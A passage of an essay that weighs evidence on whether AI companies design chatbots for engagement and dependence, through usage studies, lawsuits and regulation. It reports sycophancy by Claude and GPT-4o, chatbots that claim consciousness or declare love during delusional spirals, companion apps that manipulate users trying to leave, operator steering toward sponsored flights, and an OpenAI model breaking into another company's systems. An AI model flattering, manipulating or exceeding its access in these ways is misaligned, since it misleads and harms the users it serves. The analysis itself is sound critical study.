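Three months later, Anthropic published *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study of people who ask Claude what they should do in their own lives. The study started with a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and found that about 38,000 of those, or 6%, were requests for guidance. Another Claude model then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, for instance by giving in when challenged or praising an idea more than it deserved.

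It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The spirituality figure is hard to interpret because it isn't clear how firmly an assistant should challenge someone's faith. The relationship cases are clearer. In some, Claude agreed that an absent partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and in others it helped someone read ordinary friendliness as romantic interest.

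Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% elsewhere, and Claude was twice as likely to be sycophantic when they did. Anthropic attributes this sycophancy to training that makes Claude helpful and empathetic. If so, the flattery is a by-product of that training, and users bring it out when they insist.

Anthropic focused on relationships, where it found the most cases of flattery in total. It wrote artificial scenarios based on the ways people push back, and trained new models on replies that another copy of Claude had graded against the company's constitution. Claude Opus 4.7 was then tested on real conversations in which earlier versions had flattered the user. It flattered users about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it improved on other subjects too. Much else had changed between the two models, so Anthropic does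 not claim that the new training caused the improvement.

This is modest evidence against an engagement motive at Anthropic. The company looked for a fault that users tend to reward, published the rate and tried to reduce it using a standard other than users' approval. But publishing such findings also earns the company a reputation for candour, and it decides which ones to publish.

### Love messages and long conversations

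Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) got their data from users instead of a company. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, they collected the chat histories of 19 people who reported that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, the model whose withdrawal led attached users to protest. Some of these people believed they had discovered faster-than-light travel or awakened a conscious machine. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

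The researchers drew up 28 labels, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be conscious, and had a Gemini model apply them to every message. The model agreed with the majority of human labellers 78% of the time. The researchers then looked at which labels predicted how much longer a conversation would continue. When the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, more than twice as many messages followed, on average, as after a message without it. Conversations also went on longer after the chatbot claimed to be conscious or told users that their ideas had grand significance.

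This correlation can't show that OpenAI built a chatbot that uses romance to keep people talking. Someone who is falling in love with a chatbot will write romantic messages and keep talking, whatever the chatbot replies. The analysis allowed for how far into the conversation a message came, but it could not allow for how the person felt when writing it. The chatbot was also 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages if the user had just done so, which suggests that it was often following the user's lead. And every participant had been harmed, so there is no comparison with people who flirted briefly with a chatbot and were not harmed.

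Moore and colleagues say in their abstract that romantic talk could either promote heavy use or result from it, and they call for research on causes. But in their conclusion they write that such themes "promoted extremely long conversations", a causal claim that their analysis can't support.

Even if the chatbot's declarations of love did make people stay, that would not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted this. The model could have learned the behaviour from fiction or from users' ratings, and OpenAI had little to gain from very long sessions by subscribers on a flat fee. The logs do show that anyone at the company who looked for the behaviour could have found it in thousands of messages. OpenAI could test its effect on conversation length much better than outsiders can, by comparing how long similar users talked before and after an update that made its model less affectionate.

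### Guided modes as a test

If people want finished answers from assistants, few of them are likely to turn on a setting that withholds them. Companies have offered such settings since 2025. Anthropic introduced learning mode for Claude in April, at first for universities. OpenAI added study mode to ChatGPT at the end of July, and Google added guided learning to Gemini about a week later.

In each product the user has to choose the mode, and a student who tires of its questions can just as easily switch it off or paste the same problem into an ordinary chat. Pupils with the hint-giving tutor in the Turkish school, by contrast, had no other chatbot to use.

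The test has been running for more than a year, but none of these usage reports includes the results. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which runs to September 2026, breaks messages down by topic, purpose, age group and region, but not by whether study mode was on. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports in these studies how many people use a guided mode, how soon they leave it or how much they learn.

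Even reliable figures on how many students use study mode would need careful interpretation. If only 2% used it, to take an invented number, the other 98% might have rejected it, never noticed it, or forgotten about it. And if its users got better marks, that could be because keen students are more likely to switch it on.

An optional learning mode can be seen as respecting people's choices, since the company provides it for those who want to learn and leaves the decision to them. Most users of an assistant are not doing homework and might resent being quizzed. Students are also entitled to decide which skills they care about. A chemistry student may want to understand a reaction thoroughly but have no interest in learning to format the bibliography.

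The other reading is that the mode is for show. In *Navigating AI in education together*, Anthropic promises schools tools that put deep understanding above "convenient shortcuts", while the same assistant supplies the shortcut to anyone who hasn't changed the setting. A company that expects most pupils to ignore such a mode gives up little by offering it, and can still show it to teachers and regulators. An optional mode also relies on self-control from the person with the deadline, who is the least likely to exercise it.

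The switch's existence fits both readings, so how the company treats it is more informative. An assistant could offer the guided mode when someone pastes in what looks like an exercise, remember the choice, and let a school keep the mode on for its pupils. The company could make that offer to a random half of students and compare both groups' later work without help. Students who declined would still count in the group that got the offer, so that keen students choosing the mode wouldn't skew the comparison. Outsiders can approximate this trial in a classroom, but only the companies can run it on the product people use at home, because they control the switch and the logs.

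## Evidence from courts, investigations and statutes

A company can keep its logs, test results and internal messages to itself until a court or regulator orders it to hand them over. During discovery in American civil lawsuits, each side must produce documents the other asks for, and its staff may have to answer questions under oath. Discovery could uncover a record of why a company chose direct answers over hints, which the leaked memos lack.

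Courts and legislators also have to decide what "deliberate" means. Someone who sues over an addictive product may have to prove that the company wanted that result, that it knew of the risk and went ahead, or only that it was careless. The claims in a complaint are one side's allegations until a judge or jury has weighed the evidence.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

The best-known test of these ideas concerned social media. On 25 March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in designing and operating their platforms, according to Bloomberg Law's *How a Social Media Trial Verdict Threatens Big Tech* (2026). The plaintiff was a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and said the platforms had turned her personal struggles into depression, body dysmorphia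 and suicidal thoughts, as The Next Web's *A jury just told Meta and YouTube their platforms are defective products* (2026) reports.

Her lawyers challenged the design of the platforms rather than the posts and videos on them. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online companies from liability for what their users publish. It defeated a 2017 lawsuit against the dating app Grindr, but courts have since become more open to claims about design (Bond, *Verdicts against Meta and Google may bring a new era*, 2026). Kaley's lawyers pointed to autoplay and infinite scroll, which keeps a feed from ending (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). They also pointed to beauty filters (Harrison Dupré, *Meta's Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*, 2026).

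The jury saw internal documents in which Meta executives discussed how to attract and retain young users. In his closing argument, Kaley's lawyer said Meta and Google documents showed that the companies understood how addictive their platforms could be, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million* (2026). Meta blamed her difficult upbringing, and YouTube argued that it was more like television than social media. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the total to Meta.

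Press reports differ on what the verdict shows about intent. Bond writes that the jury found the companies had deliberately designed their apps to be addictive. The finding of negligence does not establish that, because a company is negligent if it fails to take reasonable care, whatever it intended.

The jury also found that both companies had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", which California law requires for punitive damages. The plaintiff must prove this by "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard than the one for negligence. The statute defines malice as either intent to injure or despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" for the rights or safety of others. Conscious disregard is also enough for oppression, while fraud involves intentional deceit or concealment. The jury could therefore have made this finding without concluding that the companies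 meant to hurt people.

The finding is therefore evidence that the jury, after seeing the documents, believed the companies knew of a danger and accepted it, which is one reading of "deliberately designed". It doesn't establish that anyone at Meta or Google wanted users to be addicted, and the law did not require Kaley to prove that.

### What happened after the verdict

The trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and Google said YouTube would appeal too. Bond reports that many people expect the Supreme Court to eventually rule on whether companies can be liable for design in this way.

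Other cases have had mixed results. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect children from sexual exploitation, a different harm from compulsive use. In November, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

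In a larger case that dealt more directly with purpose, several states accused Meta of intentionally designing addictive products. A federal judge let most of the case go to trial, as reported in Law360's *Meta Social Media Addiction MDL Headed For August Trial*. The trial began in Oakland in August 2026, but Meta settled within ten days. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that 52 state and territorial attorneys general joined the agreement. Meta will pay up to $17.1 billion and admitted no wrongdoing.

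The settlement changes Meta's products but leaves open whether the company meant to addict users. Teenagers will get daily time limits, night-time restrictions and prompts to pause, though infinite scroll can stay. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's internal documents and communications to check that the company complies. But the states apparently must keep the audit reports confidential, so the public may learn less from the audits than it would have from a full trial.

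About $5 billion of the payment depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept comparable obligations. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who meet a restriction on one app move to another. The risk of losing users to competitors is real, although the argument also suits Meta, which wants its rivals to face the same restrictions. The maker of an assistant that gave hints by default would face the same risk, and a rule that applied to every company would remove it.

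### What carries over to chatbots

Lawyers suing AI companies see the Los Angeles verdict as a model. It came from a bellwether trial, a test case that helps both sides judge how similar claims might fare. The verdict does not bind other juries, so The Next Web overstates its force by calling it a legal precedent.

In one respect, chatbot makers are more exposed than social media companies. Harrison Dupré points out that a chatbot's words come from the company's own system, not from other users. That makes Section 230 harder to invoke and gives lawyers less need to separate the product's design from its content. Character.AI, which runs a companion app, argued that its chatbot's output was protected speech. The judge rejected the argument and let most of that family's claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

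Comparing features helps the critics less. Autoplay starts another video without a request, while an assistant that solves an equation has done what the user asked. Teaser endings are more like autoplay, because they are meant to prompt another exchange after the first has finished. A jury could therefore accept an argument about engagement hooks but reject it for direct answers.

Kaley also had an injury that a court could recognise, and the jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in it. A student who has become somewhat worse at algebra would struggle to put a value on the loss, and struggle more to prove that an AI assistant caused it. Lawyers choose cases with severe harm, so discovery will tend to produce documents about suicide, delusions and attachment. Even if a company lost every one of these cases, its discussions about homework might not be disclosed.

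### Raine and the other lawsuits against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and isolated him from the people close to him. In an amended complaint that October, they alleged that OpenAI had weakened its safeguards for conversations about self-harm in order to keep users engaged. According to the family, one change was instructing the model to continue these conversations instead of refusing to discuss self-harm.

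A changed rule like the one alleged is weak evidence by itself. A company might tell its model to stay in a conversation because longer conversations raise a metric, or because someone in crisis could be worse off if the chatbot left. Staff messages from the time explaining the change could show which reason the company had.

Lawyers for other families made a broader claim in late 2025, in a memorandum filed with Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency, and list these features:

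- a memory that stores intimate personal details
- human-like mannerisms that convey empathy
- heightened sycophancy
- "algorithmic insistence on multi-turn engagement"
- availability around the clock

Constant availability and memory are weak evidence of motive, because search engines are also always available and memory has obvious uses. Sycophancy and pressing users to continue the conversation are stronger evidence, though preference training can also produce sycophancy unintentionally. The list doesn't include giving users finished answers. The lawyers mention schoolwork only to help show how many young people use ChatGPT.

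They also allege that OpenAI released the product without reasonable testing and failed to warn people about its risks. They could prove either claim without showing that OpenAI planned to make anyone dependent. Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026* describes the accusation as "knowingly releasing" a sycophantic and addictive chatbot, which is close to alleging that OpenAI foresaw dependence and accepted it.

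OpenAI responded publicly to the Raine case in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025). It said the complaint quoted selected parts of Adam's chats that needed more context, and that its reply to the court included difficult facts about his mental health and circumstances. These are arguments about what caused his death. The statement also describes OpenAI's safeguards, but it does not address the charge that OpenAI put engagement first.

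OpenAI also submitted the full chat transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them. It cited the sensitivity of the material, which is a fair reason. The family later chose to keep only some of the transcripts sealed. Even when a court obtains evidence, outsiders may wait a long time to see it or never see it.

In February 2026 a judge in San Francisco brought together twelve cases, including Raine. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The judge also paused the cases and barred new discovery motions until a coordinating judge took over. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published the same day, describes the families as still learning whether they can hold the company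 legally responsible.

A separate federal wrongful death suit against OpenAI is also going ahead. OpenAI asked for it to be halted in favor of the coordinated state cases, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. By the same logic, proof that OpenAI knew users could become emotionally attached would not prove that it knew they could lose skills.

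#### The states' lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states also present the models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company was working to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency.

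The lawsuits also allege harm to critical thinking. That allegation is closer to the claim that assistants do people's thinking for them than the families' list of features is. But it is a minor part of the suits, which focus on physical harm, children, data collection and AI agents that act against their users' wishes.

The states coordinated their eight lawsuits and share the same lawyers, and long passages of the suits are identical, so they don't amount to eight independent investigations that reached the same conclusion. The number of suits reflects how many attorneys general wanted to act more than how much evidence they have.

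The charge of false safety claims may be easier to prove than manipulation. States generally don't have to prove that a company intended to mislead consumers, although their laws differ. If the states win on that charge, a court might never decide why OpenAI's models flattered people. The litigation could still produce useful documents, because the dispute over what OpenAI told parents is partly about what its staff knew.

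### What regulators have asked for

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has asked about engagement most directly. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions, including how the companies make money from user engagement, turn users' messages into replies and test for harm before and after release, and what they do to limit harm to children.

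These questions would help to tell companies' motives apart, especially if a company had to describe its engagement targets and safety tests side by side. But the Commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and such studies can take years. In December 2020 it ordered social media and video companies to answer similar questions, and it published its report in September 2024. The chatbot orders concern companionship, so a company could answer them fully without discussing how its assistant handles homework.

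All 16 requests in the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (August 2026) concern the security and testing of OpenAI's models, beginning with a July incident in which an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems. None concerns engagement, retention or dependence, so the subpoena is not evidence about whether chatbots are designed to make users dependent.

One request could still turn up something relevant by accident. Alabama asked OpenAI to identify every employee who had raised any concern about "the safety or security of any model testing", and to produce the related documents. A broad reading might include staff who had misgivings about the flattering GPT-4o update, but OpenAI could reasonably answer that the state was asking about hacking. Knowles (2026) reports that in September, Alabama's Katherine Robertson said the company had not handed over everything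 the state wanted.

New York's demand seems more promising. In June 2026 the state subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of a coalition of attorneys general. The subpoena seeks records on advertising, user data and the protection of minors, and OpenAI says it is cooperating, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). The advertising records could show whether OpenAI measured how longer conversations affect ad revenue. They would be less likely to explain how its models came to answer directly, since they did so long before OpenAI introduced ads.

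### Laws about purpose and laws about effect

A law that bans only designs intended to be addictive requires proof of what a company's managers wanted. A law that bans designs based on their effect depends less on such proof, but it could also ban a product that people use constantly because it is good. Legislators therefore usually add another condition, such as deception or serious harm.

| Rule | What it forbids or requires | Does the company have to intend the result? |
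| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm | No, the effect can be enough |
| EU Digital Services Act | Bans interfaces on online platforms that deceive, manipulate or otherwise impair free and informed choice | No |
| California's companion chatbot law | Requires disclosure, a protocol for suicidal users, and extra protection for minors | No, a company breaks it by failing to do these things |
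| China's draft rules on human-like AI | Bans making dependence a design goal | Yes, for this ban |

#### The European Union

Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones, used "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting someone's behaviour. The word "purposefully" seems to require intent, but "or the effect" means that at least the distortion itself need not be intended.

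Under the European Commission's guidelines on the ban, even the first phrase can cover a system that learned to manipulate people in training, for instance by exploiting human feedback, without its provider intending this. Williams and colleagues produced that behaviour when they trained a model on simulated users' ratings. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but if courts follow them, a company could not defend a manipulative assistant by saying that it hadn't meant to build one.

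The other conditions are hard to meet. The technique must appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Flattery that persuaded someone to stop taking vital medicine might qualify, but an offer to explain one more thing about baseball would not. A correct solution to an equation is hard to call manipulative or deceptive, even if the pupil learns nothing from it.

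The Digital Services Act sets a lower threshold. It does not require significant harm, and according to its preamble, dark patterns can distort choices "either on purpose or in effect". But its rule on dark patterns covers online platforms, which store information from users and spread it to the public. A private conversation with an assistant does not obviously fit that description. The Commission has also been planning a Digital Fairness Act to deal with addictive design and other consumer problems. Its relevance to assistants would depend on whether its definition of addictive design extends beyond features such as infinite scroll.

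#### California

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that they are talking to an AI. Operators must also publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts, and people injured by a violation can sue.

An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging greater use. Legislators removed that provision, so the law requires companies to interrupt long sessions but does not restrict how they encourage them.

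The law defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, so an assistant such as ChatGPT could arguably qualify. But it exempts bots used only for certain purposes, including customer service and technical assistance. None of the duties it imposes addresses chatbots giving users finished answers.

#### China

In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. Under the draft, providers could not make it a design goal to replace social interaction, control users' psychology, or encourage addiction and dependence. Of the rules compared here, this one most closely matches the accusation that companies design chatbots to make people dependent.

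A rule that depends on purpose would also be easy to avoid, because a company that always chose the version that kept the most users could end up with dependent users without making dependence a goal. The draft partly covered this gap with duties that apply whatever the purpose. A provider would have to remind people to pause after two hours of continuous use, offer an easy way to leave, and not obstruct anyone who wanted to go. Some companion apps in the study of farewells would have broken the rule against obstruction.

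Provisions can be dropped before a draft becomes law, as happened with California's bill, so the Chinese draft is better evidence of what a regulator feared than of what Chinese companies must do. It was also concerned with emotional interaction, so it was not aimed at an assistant that solves every homework problem without such interaction.

### Can the law reach lost skills?

These rules mostly protect people from deception and attachment, and minors from harm. They don't easily cover letting a chatbot think for you, because an adult may choose to do that, get a correct answer and be content with the result. Legislators who wanted to protect skills would have to decide whose skills matter and when a company must withhold something its customer asked for.

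A state could bring a narrower case for false advertising if a company told schools that its assistant improved learning while its own trials showed that pupils who had used it did worse when working without it. The state would not have to prove that anyone intended to make pupils dependent, or that giving direct answers was wrong in itself. It would need the trial results, and investigators would have to request them specifically.

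## Telling an engagement motive from a neutral product decision

A feature such as an offer of further help can serve users, raise the number of messages, or both. One way to identify the motive is to ask whether the company would have made the same decision if the feature didn't increase use. If so, perhaps because the feature is cheaper or more helpful, the decision is neutral, even if a manager is pleased that usage rose. If the company would have dropped or changed the feature, it has an engagement motive.

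Even proof of an engagement motive would not show that a company meant to make users dependent, since it can want people to come back without wanting them to be unable to stay away.

Research on dark patterns offers limited help in telling what designers intended. *A Critical Review on Designer Intent in Implementing Deceptive Patterns* (Havinen, Silvennoinen and Mäenpää) found that researchers often state as fact that designers did or did not intend to deceive, without citing evidence. The few studies that have examined intent suggest a mixture of causes: clients and managers pressured designers, some designers did not understand the consequences of their work, and some thought they were improving the product.

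### Whose motive is it?

A large company may have no single person whose motive explains a feature. Bant and Faugno (2024), in *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality*, argue that legal rules which look for one guilty mind work for small firms but fail for large ones, where many employees each know a part of the story. They cite the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who have studied how a group can reach positions that its members do not hold. Suppose three managers vote on whether to keep a feature, and each would remove it only if it is both harmful and cheap to remove:

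| Manager | Is it harmful? | Is it cheap to remove? | Vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | Yes | Remove |
| B | Yes | No | Keep |
| C | No | Yes | Keep |

Suppose most of a company's managers think a feature is harmful and most think it is easy to remove, but the company keeps it. An outsider who saw a summary of their opinions would conclude that the company had knowingly kept a harmful feature it could easily have removed, even though the only manager who believed both things voted to remove it.

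In *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, Bant (2025) proposes inferring a company's intentions from the systems it runs, including their default settings and how it responds to errors. Two judges of Australia's High Court have used similar reasoning. Bant compares the company to a cook who claims to be following a cake recipe but makes pancakes. The first batch could be a mistake. If the cook keeps making pancakes and never changes the recipe, the cook has to show that pancakes weren't the plan.

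By this reasoning, AI companies certainly intend their assistants to answer directly, because they have run them that way for years. But Bant distinguishes intending to run a system from intending a particular result, so we can't tell from the default alone whether a company also wants users to become dependent.

### Six tests

The following questions are useful because a company with an engagement motive might answer them differently from a company without one. Each has a weakness, so none is enough by itself.

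#### Which metric decided the launch?

If a company released the version that brought more people back but did no better on anything else, engagement decided the launch. Two entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) show how much the deciding measure can vary. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model within a week because its monitoring tools had flagged more of the model's content. In January 2026, it shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking normally works before replying because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". OpenAI did not specify whether it had observed this in ratings, return visits or something else.

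This test is limited because a metric can rise for good or bad reasons. Retention improves when an assistant becomes more accurate, but also when it becomes more flattering. A company could also pursue retention through a metric that looks like quality control, as Chai's trials showed.

#### What did the company do when engagement and user benefit pulled apart?

If a change both helps users and brings them back, a company would make it whether it wanted to help users or to increase engagement. Its choice is better evidence of its motive when the change does only one of these. OpenAI faced roughly this choice with the flattering GPT-4o update, and released it. By the time OpenAI withdrew the update, public complaints had made it bad for business too. A company's behaviour before outsiders notice a problem is therefore better evidence of its motive than its behaviour afterwards.

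However, a company discovers such a conflict only if it measures what users gain. It can count return visits automatically, but to detect a loss of learning it has to test how people perform without the assistant. A company that never runs such tests will have no conflict on record and will look better than one that does.

#### Does behaviour differ between products with different revenue models?

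A company could run the same model in a free product with ads, a subscription without ads and a service that businesses pay for by volume. If teaser endings appeared only in the product with ads, it would be hard to attribute them to the model's training.

Such a difference is technically easy to create, because an operator can change what a model recommends without retraining it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a chatbot's operator nudged 23 models towards sponsored flights. Most recommended a flight that cost about twice as much.

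A finding of no difference would be weaker evidence, because subscriptions also reward return visits and a company may use one design everywhere to save work. Advertising can also reward good service as well as bad. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of a platform that sells both ads and subscriptions, assumes that better assistance can make the ads more valuable, while the ads reduce the benefit to users.

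Companion apps show how easily this test can mislead. In the study of farewells by De Freitas and colleagues, PolyBuzz and Talkie, which carried ads, responded manipulatively 59% and 57% of the time. Chai also carried ads, but its rate was 13.5%. Replika and Character.ai, which the study does not list among the apps with ads, had rates of 31% and 26.5%. Chai had the lowest rate of these five apps even though its developer had published its aim of prioritising engagement two years earlier.

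Flourish was the only one of the six apps without manipulative replies. It is run by a public benefit corporation, a type of company with a stated social purpose, and sold no premium add-ons at the time. That fits the idea that revenue matters, but Flourish is also a wellness app, and a single app can't show which of these differences explains the lack of manipulative replies.

#### Does the feature extend use beyond what the task needs?

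An engagement hook, by definition, goes beyond what the user's request needs. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) quotes a stricter definition, under which attention-capturing dark patterns maximise use "against the person's will".

Researchers can measure how much people use a chatbot against their will if those people have said what they want. In one of De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, people who got an ordinary reply to their goodbye stayed for another 16 seconds on average, while those whose chatbot said it had one more thing to say stayed for 98 seconds. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they wanted to leave.

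Most tasks don't end so clearly. Someone who asks for a dinner recipe may welcome a question about allergies. *Feedback on Forced Follow-Up Prompts in ChatGPT*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, calls the constant closing questions artificial but suggests they are there both to encourage engagement and to help people who might not know how to respond. This test also misses anything that brings people back without lengthening the visit, such as a direct answer that builds a habit.

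#### How easily can users change the default?

A company that wants users to have a choice will make the alternative easy to find and will remember what they chose. ChatGPT lets users adjust its warmth and emoji use, and paying users can set how long it thinks. *Just Ask for a Table* found that users could avoid the sponsored recommendations of twelve models with a request of about thirty tokens (roughly twenty words).

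But users wouldn't think to ask for a table unless they knew the chatbot was steering them. Most people leave most settings alone, so a company can offer a switch and still expect most users to keep the default. A switch may also be hard to find just because the menu is cluttered.

#### What did the company know about the effects, and when?

*Shaping the Institutional Mind* (2025), a philosophy paper on when a group can be said to have mental states, opens with documents from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson that leaked in 1994. In one, from 1963, the company's chief lawyer called nicotine addictive, which the industry publicly denied for decades afterwards. Nothing comparable has come out about AI assistants.

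A company can know about a harm and regret it, though, so knowledge doesn't prove motive. This test can also count against companies that do research. Anthropic has published experiments and usage studies that reflect badly on assistants, and critics can now quote them. Bant and Faugno describe the same problem in company law, where boards escape responsibility by knowing little about what their employees do. Investigators should therefore also ask what a company chose not to measure.

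### Five features compared

The table applies four of the tests. It leaves out launch metrics, because only the flattering GPT-4o update has a public record of what decided the release. It also leaves out revenue models, because no one seems to have published a comparison of the same assistant with and without ads.

| Feature | When benefit and engagement conflicted | Does it extend use? | How users can change it | What was known |
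| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answers | No public record | No, visits tend to be shorter | Guided mode or a written request | Harm to pupils' learning, published in 2024 |
| Closing offers | OpenAI reduced teasers after complaints | Teasers do, useful offers may not | A written request | Complaints by March 2026 |
| Flattery | OpenAI released it despite testers' doubts, then withdrew it | It can | Tone settings, which may not make advice more honest | Staff concerns before April 2025 |
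| Memory | No public record | Not directly, but it makes leaving harder | Switching it off | Little published |
| Break reminders | OpenAI added them five months after publishing its study of heavy use | No, they interrupt it | One click to keep chatting | Heavy users were worse off on average, published March 2025 |

The case for an engagement motive is strongest with flattery, because of OpenAI's record with GPT-4o. Even with that model, OpenAI seems to have wanted users' approval rather than the flattery itself.

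Teaser endings do badly on the question of extra use, but ordinary offers of help need not.

An engagement motive isn't needed to explain why chatbots give direct answers. In March 2026, OpenAI advertised GPT-5.4 as delivering what people asked for with "less back and forth", and said that users could correct its plan while it worked, "without additional turns". That would be an odd selling point for a company trying to lengthen conversations. A company that wanted people to return might advertise this, but so might one that only wanted to make a good product.

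The benefits of a chatbot's memory feature to users and to the company are hard to separate. One test is whether users can take their saved memories to a competitor. If a company made exporting them difficult without a technical or privacy reason, that would be better evidence than the memory feature itself that the company wanted to lock users in.

Break reminders are some evidence against an engagement motive, but only if they get users to take breaks. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) quotes OpenAI's promise to keep tuning them so that they "feel natural and helpful". Reminders that users like but ignore would meet that standard without reducing use. OpenAI could test whether the reminders work by withholding them from a random sample of long sessions and publishing the difference in session length.

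### How much should each piece of evidence count?

People often treat any behaviour that a greedy company might show as evidence of greed. What matters is how much likelier the behaviour is from a company with an engagement motive than from one without. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, puts this as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence with an engagement motive / probability of the evidence without one)

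Suppose someone starts by assuming a 50% chance that a company bases its assistant's behavior on what increases engagement. The probabilities in this example are invented to show the method.

| Evidence | Probability with the motive | Probability without it | Ratio | Odds afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct answers | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Teaser endings | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 4 to 1 |
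| Removal after complaints | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2 to 1 |

Direct answers don't change the odds of an engagement motive, because companies with and without that motive would probably both provide them. The teasers raise the odds to 4 to 1, or a probability of 80%. Their removal after complaints brings the odds back to 2 to 1, or about 67%, because a company without the motive would have been more willing to drop them.

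The result depends heavily on the guesses. Someone who thinks preference training often produces teasers by accident might put the probability of teasers without the motive at 0.4 instead of 0.15. The odds would then rise only to 1.5 to 1, and the removal would lower them to 3 to 4, slightly in favour of a neutral decision. Two people who disagree about a company can use this method to find which guess they disagree on, and sometimes to look for evidence about it.

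The arithmetic also shows why internal documents matter so much. Suppose reporters would have a 20% chance of finding a memo recommending teasers to increase usage if the company had the motive, and a 0.2% chance of finding something they mistook for one if it didn't. Finding the memo would multiply the odds by 100, from 2 to 1 to 200 to 1. Not finding it would multiply them by about 0.8, to 1.6 to 1. Critics without a memo therefore lack important evidence, but its absence does little to show that the company didn't have the motive.

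Teaser endings, the complaints about them and an audit that detects them are mostly one piece of evidence, so multiplying the odds for each would make someone far too confident. A critic makes a similar error by examining twenty features and reporting only the three that look worst, which leaves out seventeen pieces of evidence, some of which may count against an engagement motive.

### Does motive matter if the harm is foreseeable?

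Critics can object that people need protection from harm a company could foresee its product causing, whatever the company wanted. Some researchers and lawmakers agree. In *All 'Dark patterns' Are 'Hostile patterns'*, Timms (2025) proposes defining such designs by whether they undermine users' interests while serving the platform's, and treating intention separately. Havinen and colleagues quote a Californian privacy law that defines dark patterns by their effect, "regardless of a business's intent".

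This objection is largely right for a regulator deciding whether a company must change its product, because a pupil who has learned less is just as badly off whether or not anyone intended it.

Philosophers have long argued over whether intention changes how wrong an act is. Under the doctrine of double effect, causing a harm can be permissible as a foreseen side effect of doing good, but wrong as a means to that same good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with one bomber pilot who kills civilians to break the enemy's will and another who attacks a military target knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby.

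The same distinction applies to an assistant. If its users somehow kept all their skills, a company that makes money because the assistant's answers are convenient would be just as well off. The harm is necessary only to a company whose plan depends on people being unable to write without the assistant, because that plan would then fail.

The distinction is less clear when a company aims to retain users. If some people return because they can no longer manage alone, their dependence could be a side effect of the company's success or part of what it was aiming for. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, and according to the encyclopedia, no clear solution has emerged.

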